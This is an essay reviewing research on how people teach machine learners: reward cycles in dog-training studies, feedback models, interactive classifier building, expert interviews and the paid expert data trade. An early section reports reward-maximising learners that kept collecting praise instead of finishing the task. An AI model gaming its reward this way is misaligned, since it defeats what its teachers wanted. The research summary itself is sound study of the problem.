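The pharmacist's situation is closer to the second condition, since the screen doesn't show how the assistant interpreted "not for this patient". Sophie's players had to use one slider for different kinds of messages, and a thumbs-up button has the same ambiguity. A text box lets a teacher separate those messages, because "check the kidneys first" is clearly guidance.

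### Teachers who reward the lap

A dog that maximises reward may walk in circles forever if its owner praises every correct step, but this matters in practice only if real teachers give such praise. Ho and colleagues tested whether they do by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a cartoon dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The workers responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

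| Experiment | Teachers analysed | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs, each taking one step | 36 teachers created at least one reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 created one |
| 2a | 37 | One dog, programmed to improve | A six-step lap still earned +0.67 on the last day |
| 2b | 41 | The same, with a longer run of perfect days | The lap's total was no longer clearly above zero |
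| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Dogs or a child, run by six learning programs | Teachers reliably taught the whole task only to action-signalling learners |

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues used their own numbers for shocks and treats, but they also asked the teachers which sequences a dog would like. Of the 39 teachers, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback. For laps that mixed praise with punishment, the researchers counted a cycle only when the teacher's answers implied that the dog would gain overall.

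Fifteen of the teachers praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling model assumes. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. An action-signalling learner could also go wrong with this feedback, because it would treat praise for a backward step as evidence that going back was right. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. A program that treats each reaction as a judgment of a single action can't account for teaching in stages.

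The second set of experiments tested whether praise fades once the dog has learned, and found that it does, but slowly. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven straight days, teachers still gave an average of about +0.4 for each correct step along the way. The dog's improvement followed a fixed schedule that feedback could not affect, yet none of the 37 teachers in experiment 2a rated the dog "not responsive at all", and all of them rated their own training above the midpoint of the scale. They judged the dog's performance well (their ratings correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average), but wrongly believed they were the cause of its improvement. An expert who watches an assistant improve after a software update could easily make the same mistake.

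In the third set of experiments, the feedback did change the learner. Teachers got all six programs to stay on the path, but the four reward-maximising programs tended to keep collecting praise there instead of going into the house. Teachers did not respond by cutting the praise. In experiment 3a, they even gave slightly larger rewards to learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to end up worse trained. The result held when the learner was a dog that sometimes acted at random, a dog that never did, or a cartoon four-year-old. Each session lasted at most 100 steps, so people might find the problem with more time.

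### The same step, praised or punished

A teacher's reaction to an action can also depend on the learner's earlier behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, told Mechanical Turk workers that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green squares. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The table gives the workers' feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to +50.

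| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Sign expected if feedback measures improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright: safe but slow | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good: safe and direct | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The step was identical in all three cases, so a learner that treats feedback as a fixed verdict on an action would draw opposite conclusions from the first row and the other two. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback is better described by the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

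A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the long-term value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of carrying on as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +5, and the teacher praises it. If the learner nearly always picks the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5, and the teacher scolds the learner for choosing it. The best action's advantage falls to zero as it becomes routine, so the teacher can stop praising it.

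The last column of the table follows from this formula, but the data only partly fit it. Teachers punished the dog that had been "alright" and stayed "alright", even though its behaviour had not changed, and their feedback to it did not differ statistically from their feedback to the formerly good dog. The teachers studied by Ho and colleagues likewise kept praising steps that had become routine. Teachers seem to compare an action both with what the learner usually does and with what it ought to do.

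MacGlashan and colleagues based their learning algorithm, COACH, on the advantage idea. Feedback on an action directly raises or lowers the learner's tendency to repeat it, and a lack of feedback leaves that tendency unchanged. The older TAMER method instead predicts the reward a trainer would give for each action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that this implicitly treats feedback as independent of the learner's current behaviour.

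An experiment with a small wheeled robot showed the practical difference. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Under TAMER, the robot then drove forward, because one reward was much weaker than the earlier burst and so lowered the predicted reward for staying. Under COACH, any reward for staying strengthens staying. COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew which strategies COACH was meant to support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the approach to deep neural networks.

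Professionals probably also give less praise over time. A pharmacist might thank an assistant the first time it checks kidney function and say nothing the fiftieth time. If the system estimates the check's value from average feedback per occasion and counts silence as zero, the estimate will fall because the assistant has become reliable.

### What trainers mean by silence

Loftin and colleagues' equations for interpreting silence depend on the trainer's habits, so they counted how common each habit was. The two large groups both praised good moves, but one ignored bad moves and the other punished them. Six trainers mostly punished errors and let correct moves pass, and three rarely responded at all. The four counts add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so the counts presumably refer to training sessions, not individuals. Many participants also gave up early. Only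 71 of the 126 people in the first study finished training at least one dog.

In an experiment with simulated trainers, learners did worse when they misinterpreted the trainer's silence. Each learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted on a grid of squares. When the trainer mostly praised and seldom punished, a learner that correctly assumed this habit needed 65 steps on average, and one that inferred it along the way needed 69. A learner that expected comments on good and bad moves alike needed 153. A learner that took silence for approval failed in most runs because it counted each unpunished mistake as a success.

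Few trainers in these studies commented mainly on errors, but the habit may be common at work. The pharmacist in the ibuprofen case spoke up only when a proposal was wrong, and a busy professional has little reason to comment on correct ones. If developers base a system's assumptions on volunteers whose only job was to train a dog, the system could mistake such a person's silence for disapproval. If the system interprets silence correctly, commenting only on errors can teach it with very little feedback. Simulated trainers who mostly punished had to respond only about 11 times before a learner with the right assumption about silence identified the behaviour, compared with about 51 times for those who mostly praised.

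### Choosing the examples

A person who teaches by example mainly decides which cases to show. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to train an image recogniser on three similar objects from their homes, such as three spice jars. Only one worker claimed extensive knowledge of machine learning, and 51 had never heard of it or didn't know what it does. Each worker took 30 photographs of each object, tested the recogniser on 15 new photographs, and then trained it again from scratch. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and offered a bonus if the second attempt did better.

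Such a recogniser needs varied photographs, because otherwise it can learn the kitchen counter along with the jar. Most workers understood this at least in part. In the first round, 65 varied how large the object appeared and 63 varied the viewpoint, but only 39 varied the background and 19 the lighting. Eleven varied all four. Another 23 varied nothing, and five of them explained that they were aiming for consistency. One said, "I figured I needed to be consistent". Consistency deprives the recogniser of the variety it needs, though it is sensible for many kinds of measurement. A further 47 varied their photographs unevenly, for instance turning one jar around but not the others.

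Many workers also assumed that the recogniser would read the labels. One wanted it to recognise cereals by name, although it only matched visual patterns. Almost everyone photographed the label side, which helped because similar packages differ most in their labels. A good result would therefore not have corrected the misunderstanding.

Workers tested their recognisers less thoroughly than they trained them. Thirty used no variation in their test photographs, and the rest tended to vary them less than in training. Some had photographed a package with its lid open during training, but none tested the recogniser on such a photograph. The tests therefore included few hard cases, so the recognisers scored well. When Hong and colleagues asked what they would do differently, 22 workers said they would change nothing, and another 19 had no idea what to change. The recognisers of those 22 workers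 averaged 0.98 out of 1 on the workers' own test photographs, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications.

In the second round, fewer people varied the background. This was the only statistically significant change, and it was for the worse. Hong and colleagues suspect that workers were making their training photographs more like their test photographs to get a higher score. Someone who chooses both sets of photographs can raise the score this way without improving the recogniser.

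These workers were not professionals, but they could have correctly labelled any photograph of their own spice jars. They did not know what the learner could detect, which differences would confuse it, or how to test for that confusion. A pharmacist knows far more about which patients are hard cases, which should help in choosing examples. But pharmacy training does not cover how to tell whether a model has learned to recognise failing kidneys or only the layout of one ward's forms.

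## Experiments in which subject experts build models

The crowd workers who photographed spice jars had no help choosing examples or judging results. Advocates of machine teaching think a good tool can supply most of that help, so that someone who knows the subject can build a working model alone. They have argued for this more than tested it. In most of the tests, the teachers were students, volunteers new to machine learning, technology company staff or simulations, and the tasks needed no professional knowledge.

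### The case for teaching directly

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Machine Teaching* that machine learning specialists are too scarce and expensive to build the many useful models that would each serve one small purpose, such as helping a paralegal sift the briefs for a single case. They estimate that there are tens of thousands of machine learning experts, hundreds of thousands of data scientists and tens of millions of domain experts.

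They also describe how a product team usually works. Someone writes labelling guidelines, sends out perhaps 50,000 examples to be labelled, discovers from the labels that the guidelines were wrong, and starts again. A machine learning expert then chooses an algorithm, and engineers adjust the features it uses. One round typically takes weeks, and by the time the model breaks, the people who understood it may have left. If one subject expert can do the whole job, most of these handovers are unnecessary.

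Teachers also change their minds. In the paper's example, someone building a classifier for gardening web pages first counts botanical gardens as gardening and later decides against it. With plain labels, they have to find and relabel every such page. If they had given botanical gardens their own subcategory of "gardening", they could move the whole subcategory in one step.

Simard and colleagues prefer powerful algorithms to direct teaching where labelled data is plentiful, as in speech recognition. They also accept that a specialist who tunes the training will always get a better model, and compare the loss in quality to what programmers gave up when they stopped writing machine code by hand.

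Pinhanez objects to labels for a different reason, arguing that they carry too little of an expert's knowledge. Expecting a model to recover expertise from labels is, in this account, like grinding beef to fit through a narrow tube and expecting a steak at the other end. Pinhanez adds that experts dislike labelling, and that people who do it get bored and apply standards that shift over time.

As a remedy, Pinhanez proposes a system that a whole profession teaches at once. In an invented example, nutritionists build an assistant for people with diabetes by playing patients and correcting its answers. When two of them teach it contradictory things, the system refers the matter to a forum. Nurses join later to teach it plainer language. Pinhanez also lists likely problems. An expert may find that the system behaves differently from last week because a colleague has taught it something else.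 A faction may also take it over, as users did when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be offensive. Neither paper reports an experiment.

### The teaching loop

Simard and colleagues propose a loop. The teacher searches a large set of unlabelled documents for one that the model gets wrong, labels it correctly and retrains the model. If the model still gets it wrong, either some label is mistaken or the model lacks a feature that would distinguish this document from the others. A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as how many words from a given list a text contains. The teacher fixes the label or adds the feature, retrains the model and looks for the next error.

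Suppose our pharmacist has several thousand incident reports and wants the ones about drugs given to patients with weak kidneys. For each word list, the tool computes x = ln(1 + the number of listed words in the report), a feature that Simard and colleagues give as an example. A simple model then turns the features into a probability:

P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training sets the numbers b, w₁ and w₂. The pharmacist supplies only labels and word lists.

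1. The pharmacist searches for "kidney", finds a report of an overdose in a patient with kidney failure, and labels it "yes". A few reports drawn at random get "no".
2. To explain the difference, the pharmacist makes a list: kidney, renal, dialysis.
3. The tool retrains. Say it settles on b = −2 and w₁ = 4. A report with one listed word now scores 68%, and a report with none scores 12%.
4. The pharmacist opens some reports that the model accepts. One reads "Renal clinic moved to level 3", which is a false alarm. Looking among the rejected reports as well, the pharmacist finds "creatinine 310, dose not reduced". Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function, so this is a miss.
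5. The pharmacist adds "creatinine" to the first list and starts a second one: clinic, moved, appointment. If training gives the second list a weight of −4 and leaves the rest alone, the notice about the clinic drops to 3% and the creatinine report rises to 68%.

Both errors are gone. But the model had accepted the report "dialysis patient given double dose at clinic" at 68%, and now scores it at 12%. The pharmacist won't find out unless that report happens to come up.

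Explaining a concept is hard to separate from choosing examples of it. Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020), in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to teach an imaginary learner called Pixie, voiced by a researcher, to recognise things in pictures, such as a person playing tennis. The teachers began with the typical case and added exceptions after seeing counterexamples, and one said that an unusual bird's nest forced a change of approach. People seem to find out part of what they mean by looking at cases, so they will give poor explanations if a tool shows them a poor selection. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, found that a visual map of the unlabelled data helped people choose examples. Early in training, people using the map built classifiers as good as those they built with keyword search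 and similar aids, from fewer labels and with features that generalised better.

### How close newcomers came

In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) had people work through the whole loop. They first watched six members of the research group that had developed the method, each with more than a year's practice. Each had 35 minutes to build a classifier for articles about film and television from a set of 90,000 news articles and blog posts. The features were lists of keywords, as in the pharmacist's case.

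Five of the six began with a keyword search for positive examples, and three drew random documents to find negative ones. While the model's scores for the two kinds still overlapped, all six labelled documents it classified with low confidence, a technique that Simard and colleagues had dismissed as trivial. They looked for documents the model would get wrong once the scores had separated. They treated a false positive as a sign of a missing topic. For example, if the model classified a White House press release as positive, they would add a list of words about politics. None of them fixed every error, and they generally tolerated mistakes on up to a fifth of their labels.

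Only one of the six tested the model on fresh documents, although all six called testing important and said they had run out of time. Their usual test was to fetch a batch of documents that the model accepts and count how many belong. This catches false alarms but misses documents that the model wrongly rejects, because they never appear in the batch.

Wall and colleagues turned these habits into prompts, such as a suggestion to find and label ten positive examples by keyword search. They recruited 24 people who reported little or no familiarity with machine learning and gave them about 15 minutes of video instruction and a quiz. The participants then had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles. Some received the prompts, which a hidden researcher sent according to fixed rules. Three teachers with more experience did the task without prompts.

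| Teachers | Mean labels | Mean keywords | Mean features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 91 | 131 | 11 | 0.29 |
| Newcomers with prompts | 72 | 61 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Newcomers without prompts | 64 | 70 | 12 | 0.22 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (P), the share of accepted documents that belong, with recall (R), the share of the documents that belong which the model accepts: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The difference between the two groups of newcomers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), as could the differences in how demanding they found the task.

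Wall and colleagues conclude that the newcomers were not far behind. The medians support this, but three experienced teachers are too few to establish it, and Wall and colleagues themselves call the three an anecdotal baseline. All the models were poor, as the researchers had expected after 45 minutes. A classifier that is right about 90% of the articles it accepts, but finds only 14% of the travel articles, would score 0.24. It would also pass the batch test with nine out of ten, so its teacher could reasonably think it was finished.

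The newcomers could ask the researchers whether an article counted as travel. That is sensible if the aim is to study teaching technique, but it means the experiment did not measure what subject knowledge contributes. A pharmacist building a classifier knows the subject but has nobody to ask about teaching technique.

### Rules against labels

When an expert has little time, asking about a rule may be more useful than asking about a document, because one accepted rule can label hundreds of documents. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) built a system that asks both kinds of question, described in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*. It picks a document, asks the expert to label it, and then proposes rules that agree with the label. After a news story about India's prime minister was labelled "World", the system proposed giving that label to any story containing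 "prime minister", and the expert accepted. It proposed the same rule for "international", but the expert rejected it because business stories use that word too. The system labels every document that an accepted rule covers and trains a classifier on the result, allowing for errors in the rules.

On six collections of texts, including spam, reviews and news, the system started with 20 labelled examples per category and was limited to 100 questions. When half the questions were about documents and half about rules, the average F1 was 82.8 out of 100. The best method that used all 100 questions on documents reached 76.1, which the mixed method matched after ten questions. Answering a question about a rule takes longer than labelling a document, but on average the mixed method still did better if each rule took about five times as long as a label. The break-even point ranged from two to nine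 times as long, depending on the collection.

A separate analysis of human-written rules found that a rule's accuracy mattered more than how many cases it covered. If that holds for the ibuprofen case, barring the drug for everyone over 80 is a worse rule to teach than barring it for patients with poor kidney function, even if the age rule covers more patients.

The "expert" in the comparison, however, was a program. It checked each rule against the true labels of all the documents the rule covered, and accepted the rule if it was right for more than a set share of them. A person sees the rule and one document, and has to guess about the rest. Karamanolakis and colleagues say that a definitive test with real experts would have cost too much. They expected better results with models stronger than RoBERTa, the 2019 model that helped to propose the rules.

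### Correcting the model's reasons

An expert can also accept a model's answer but reject its reason, or explain why an answer is wrong. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) asked 13 students without a computer science background to give this kind of feedback. Learning programs had sorted a former Enron employee's email into four folders. The students saw each message on paper with the program's reason for its choice, which was a rule, a list of keywords or a similar message. They could write any corrections they liked.

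The participants made 331 suggestions. About half (53%) told the program to look at different words, and 12% told it to give a word more or less weight. Others were harder to use, such as filing a reply with the message it answered or giving extra importance to mail from the company's chairman. Only 15% of the suggestions depended on knowledge of Enron, and most of the rest drew on common sense or ordinary English. A working professional would presumably supply more specialised knowledge, which is the hardest kind to build into a program in advance.

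In a second experiment, Stumpf and colleagues fed the suggestions about words and weights into a classifier as constraints. If a student said a word was a good sign of a folder, the classifier had to give that word a positive weight. They compared this with a classifier that received only the students' corrected folders, without their reasons. On 371 new messages, the classifier with the reasons did worse, by about 5% when the students had been shown keywords and about 3% when they had been shown similar messages. With keyword explanations, the reasons improved accuracy for only three of the 13 students.

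Most of the advice was sensible, but it still failed. Students tended to name the most obvious words, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, which the classifier had already learned. Some named too few words to change any decision. In other cases the constraints forced the classifier away from better settings it would have found by itself. The failure was therefore partly due to how the program used the advice. A third experiment tried the same suggestions with co-training, which also learns from unlabelled messages. Stumpf and colleagues took the three experiments together as evidence that such exchanges are feasible.

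These classifiers add up a weight for each word, so a correction can be made directly to a word's weight. Deep neural networks, including language models, have no per-word weights to edit in this way. *LIMEADE* (2020) says that methods for taking advice exist for transparent models, but that opaque ones are "a different story". When the pharmacist tells an assistant that its reason was wrong, the developers still have to decide what in the model should change.

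### Corrections made one at a time

Simard and colleagues believe that the features teachers choose are immune to over-training (better known as overfitting), in which a model learns accidents of its training examples. They reason that teachers choose features from general knowledge and not from those examples. A teacher building a classifier for recipes would choose the word "recipe" as a feature over the word "the", even if "the" worked better on the training examples. But in their own loop, the teacher adds a feature in response to a particular error, so the training examples can still influence the choice. The pharmacist's second word list was a response to one notice about a clinic, and it made the model miss a report about a real overdose. Wall and colleagues found that teachers who made more features tended to end up with lower scores (a correlation of −0.47), and they name overfitting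 as the likely cause.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this kind of step-by-step editing. Their 25 participants were students and researchers with some training in machine learning, not subject experts, though the model only had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each participant saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the model should use each one. For each word, the screen showed the model's F1 on 100 reviews with and without it. Wu and colleagues held back another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

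Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 visible reviews but went from 0.774 to 0.763 on the hidden ones, a fall small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). A gain of four points on 100 reviews is roughly four more reviews judged correctly. Keeping or dropping a single word, out of some 6,460 words and phrases, moved the score participants saw by four or five points on average, which suggests that this score was mostly noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the false gain to overfitting, although the participants said they had given the score little attention and relied on their own sense of the words.

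Wu and colleagues then simulated many more such users, in 97,200 runs. One simulated strategy took the worst-misjudged document, changed features until the model got it right, and moved on to the next, much as a professional corrects one case at a time. They had expected this strategy to do the most damage, but it had no reliable effect. But as a safeguard, the simulated user kept or discarded each set of changes according to the model's score on a separate set of documents. Across all strategies, editing helped slightly on film reviews and hurt slightly on tweets and spam email. It was more likely to hurt when the model had more training data.

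This is good evidence that a teacher can't judge a correction by the case that prompted it, or by a score on a small set of familiar cases, but it doesn't show that local corrections ruin models. It may also explain why rules did so well for Karamanolakis and colleagues, whose simulated expert judged each rule on every document it covered. Tools can help real teachers do some of this checking. The tool Wall and colleagues used could fetch documents containing a new feature, and four of the six experienced teachers checked their features this way. If the pharmacist had looked up reports containing "clinic" before adding the word, the overdose might have turned up in time.

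### Longer use, higher stakes and a rival team

Wall and colleagues' teachers worked for 35 or 45 minutes, and Wu and colleagues' participants for about 17. The problem with the gardening pages takes longer to appear, because teachers have to use a definition for a while before they want to change it. Drug names, forms and guidelines also change over months. Evidence on that timescale has to come from interviews with non-experts who deployed models, and from records such as those of pathologists who kept adding rules to a system in use.

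An error in these experiments meant only a misfiled email or a misclassified film review. People might label more carefully, test more or refuse to finish if a missed report could hide a pattern of overdoses. But the experienced teachers dropped testing first when time ran short, and hospital pharmacists, who are usually short of time, might do the same.

None of the experiments compared a domain expert with the alternative Simard and colleagues describe, a professional team with guidelines and 50,000 labels. A fair comparison would give both sides the same unlabelled reports, let the team consult a pharmacist, record everyone's hours, and test the two models on reports neither side had seen. The team would probably build the more accurate model. The case for direct teaching depends on how much accuracy a pharmacist working alone would lose, and on whether the pharmacist would notice the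 loss.

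## Interviews and field reports on experts at work

*Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) is a study of people who relied on the models they built. In the classifier experiments, by contrast, participants stopped after 45 minutes and nobody had to rely on the results. The paper reports interviews with 14 people who were building models for their own purposes and 10 professional consultants of the kind some of these model builders had hired, along with an online survey of another 98 people. It calls the model builders "non-experts", meaning only that they had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence.

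Most of these people knew their subject well, but few were domain experts like the pharmacist. The 14 included a botanist, a clinical researcher, a mechanical engineer, an artist who makes wearable robots, and four software engineers. Most of the whole sample had formal training in software, and only one survey respondent could not program at all. Many respondents came from two Reddit boards for machine learning hobbyists, which presumably include few people who have given up on the subject. A pharmacist starting from scratch would probably run into the same difficulties and some others.

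### Good enough accuracy

Almost all of the non-experts judged a model by percentage accuracy alone and considered the job done when it was good enough. None of them mentioned overfitting or worried about how the model would perform on new data. In several cases they put the model into use once the accuracy "looked good", unaware of likely problems such as bias.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the thing you are looking for is rare. Suppose 20 of the pharmacist's 1,000 incident reports concern drugs given to patients with weak kidneys. A model that rejects every report is 98% accurate but finds none of the 20. Someone who knows to check recall, the share of relevant reports the model finds, would notice this at once.

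When a model did badly, the non-experts usually added more data. If that failed, they tried a more complex model, and then "deep learning". None of them had ever removed or simplified a feature. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so they knew which change had caused a problem. They also monitored a model for weeks after it went into use.

The two groups differed even more before any training began. Consultants spent up to two months working out what the model should predict, whether the data could support it and what a partial success would be worth. Most non-experts turned their goal directly into a task for the model. The botanist, who wanted to detect whether plants were healthy, planned to film them, reasoning that a model should get the data biologists use. A domain expert would brief a colleague this way, but the film might not contain what the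 biologist sees.

All the non-experts in the interviews were confident that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants thought a client's trust depended on how involved the client had been, so they showed clients the model at every round of debugging and kept the algorithm explainable even when that somewhat reduced performance. If the consultants are right, building a model yourself makes you trust it whether or not it is good. Ho and colleagues' dog trainers may have shown the same effect when they took credit for improvement they had not caused.

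Yang and colleagues did not test the models or count how many were flawed, and they describe no resulting harm. Some of the models served their owners well. One developer's program recognised household noises, such as the microwave's ding. It worked only in his own home, but that was where he needed it. This limitation would matter much more in a model that one hospital ward passed on to another.

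### What gets lost on the way to a data scientist

An expert who leaves the modelling to specialists avoids these mistakes but has to explain the subject to those specialists. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed four data scientists at an international technology company about how they had learned what they needed to know for projects in law, disaster recovery, customer categorisation and sport. They interviewed no experts at this stage, so the interviews give only the data scientists' accounts.

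Time was the first obstacle. One data scientist got about an hour a week with an expert. Preparing for such meetings also took effort. To avoid wasting the time, the data scientists collected cases that the model had got wrong or that contained words they did not know.

Deciding what to do with the answers was harder. The data scientist on the legal project began by asking for the reasons behind each label, but they depended on so much background that it was unclear how to turn them into a specification for a model. A lawyer can explain a clause completely and correctly without mentioning anything a program could measure.

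Instead, the data scientist asked the experts to change a text as little as possible until the label changed, and then to discuss why. Park and colleagues call this instance perturbation. It would show whether the pharmacist's "not for this patient" was about the woman's kidneys or her age, without the pharmacist having to explain. The pharmacist would still refuse ibuprofen if she were 45 with failing kidneys, but might allow it if she were 82 with healthy ones.

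Others worked around the problem differently. One watched experts label documents line by line. In two projects, the experts gave a lecture on the basic concepts, and one data scientist could then categorise many cases without help. Another released the model first and fixed it when experts complained. This is quick, but it finds only the errors that an expert happens to notice.

The developer chooses the cases, frames the question, and judges which parts of the answer a model can use. The expert's caveats and exceptions tend to get lost, and an expert who never sees the specification can't put them back. Park and colleagues built a tool, Ziva, to collect explanations in forms that data scientists could use later. Seven data scientists found its output helpful. But the "domain experts" who supplied the explanations were 12 laboratory participants and 88 crowd workers commenting on restaurant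 reviews, a subject nearly everyone knows enough about.

### Professionals who write the answers and the marking scheme

Since 2025, a large trade has grown up in which AI companies buy this kind of explanation in bulk. The fullest description is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), published in March in The Verge with New York Magazine. Dzieza, a journalist, spoke to more than 30 workers. The article opens with Katya (a pseudonym), who had lost her work in content marketing to automation and took a job producing training data through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers.

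Katya's story has since appeared in several places, including the blog beSpacific, which printed extracts, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), which ran a translation in October 2026. These versions all come from a single interview with one worker.

AI companies wanted this material, in Dzieza's account, because training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever and were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. Nothing similar exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so the companies began paying professionals to write down what would count as a good one. The work varies by project, but the main pieces fit together like this:

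1. A professional writes a request that a user might plausibly make. On some projects it has to be a "stumper", a request that the current model fails.
2. The professional writes the ideal answer, often called the golden output.
3. The professional, or a colleague, writes a rubric listing what a good answer must contain.
4. Other workers review the rubric, or use it to grade answers from a model. Some write a "reasoning trace", which sets out each step towards the ideal answer as though the chatbot were thinking aloud.
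5. The recruiting company delivers a batch to the AI developer, and work stops while the developer finds out what the data does to the model. The next order may ask for something different.

For the woman with failing kidneys, a pharmacist's rubric might look like this. The criteria and points are invented.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not propose ibuprofen or a related drug | +5 |
| Gives kidney function as the reason | +3 |
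| Proposes paracetamol and states a daily maximum | +2 |
| Proposes a lower dose of ibuprofen instead | −5 |

An answer that proposes paracetamol with a daily maximum, but gives the patient's age as the reason instead of her kidneys, gets 7 points out of 10. The rubric therefore includes the reason, which the remark on the ward left out. It also has a gap that the pharmacist would never leave in person. It doesn't mention sleeping pills, so an answer could earn all 10 points and still recommend one that makes the woman fall.

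Some projects are far more elaborate. Mercor has had groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants act as a team in their own profession, with email accounts and calendars, and write a hundred or more documents for an imaginary assignment. One team worked on a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then used the documents to set tasks that the model would fail.

This work lies between developer-supplied labels and informal teaching. The professional supplies the knowledge and often chooses the example, as in teaching on a hospital ward. The buyer decides the kind of task, the form of the answer, how long the work should take and who reviews it. Plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits against Mercor allege that the company exerts "extraordinary control" over people it treats as independent contractors. Their claim is about employment law, but it concerns the same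 division of labour.

Professionals in this trade also see less of the learner than the pharmacist does. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Workers who find out are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One man marked to the millisecond when people in recordings started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping chatbots converse more naturally, but he did not know. Unlike Sophie's players, these teachers can't adjust to how the model responds, because they may be on another project or out of work by the time it has learned anything.

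### How many people, at what price

Most figures for the size of the trade come from the companies that sell the data. According to Fortune (2026), a Mercor spokesperson said the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Dzieza reports a different Mercor claim, that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI, a competitor, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees but doesn't make clear how many are active.

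Not everyone in these totals does expert work. Lindsay, a graphic designer whom Dzieza interviewed, spent part of 2025 working with roughly 5,000 others to tag Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended that project in November and invited the workers to an identical one at $16 an hour.

Advertised rates for specialists are much higher. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. About a year earlier, Mercor was advertising $20 to $185 an hour and paying out over $1.5 million a day, according to another Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Spread across 30,000 people, that payout is about $350 each a week, or eight hours at the $45 rate that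 first attracted Katya. This is only a rough check, because the payout and headcount figures come from different months and the payout may not be exact. But it fits Fortune's description of contractors who work anywhere from 10 hours a week to 40 or more, and it suggests that a typical participant earns far less than the advertised $400 an hour.

The share of professionals among data workers appears to be rising. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that researchers have long used to recruit study volunteers. Not all of these experts contribute technical knowledge. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes what AI companies want from reporters as, in effect, editing: deciding whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

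### What hurry does to the signal

Pay and working conditions affect what the model learns. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed had seen demands rise, deadlines shorten and pay fall as a project went on. One retail specialist had eight hours to write each "stumper", a request meant to make a chatbot fail, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to write a request that would stump them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and disguise it if so, and the buyer received it as the work of a human expert.

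Every data company forbids this, and their employees say they constantly struggle to screen it out. Interviews can't show how common it is. But the specialist's case shows that the knowledge in the data can come from somewhere else even when credentials, background checks and monitoring software are all in place.

The time records are unreliable as well. Chris, who used to work in reality television, switched off the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. He did this because colleagues who admitted to running over had disappeared from the project. A manager reading his records would conclude that the target was realistic and might well shorten it.

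Some workers also received little guidance. Chris describes asking for help and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". Workers from several professions complained of inexperienced managers who contradicted one another. Guidelines that nobody can explain do little to make many people's judgements comparable. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, had written guidelines and could ask the researchers questions.

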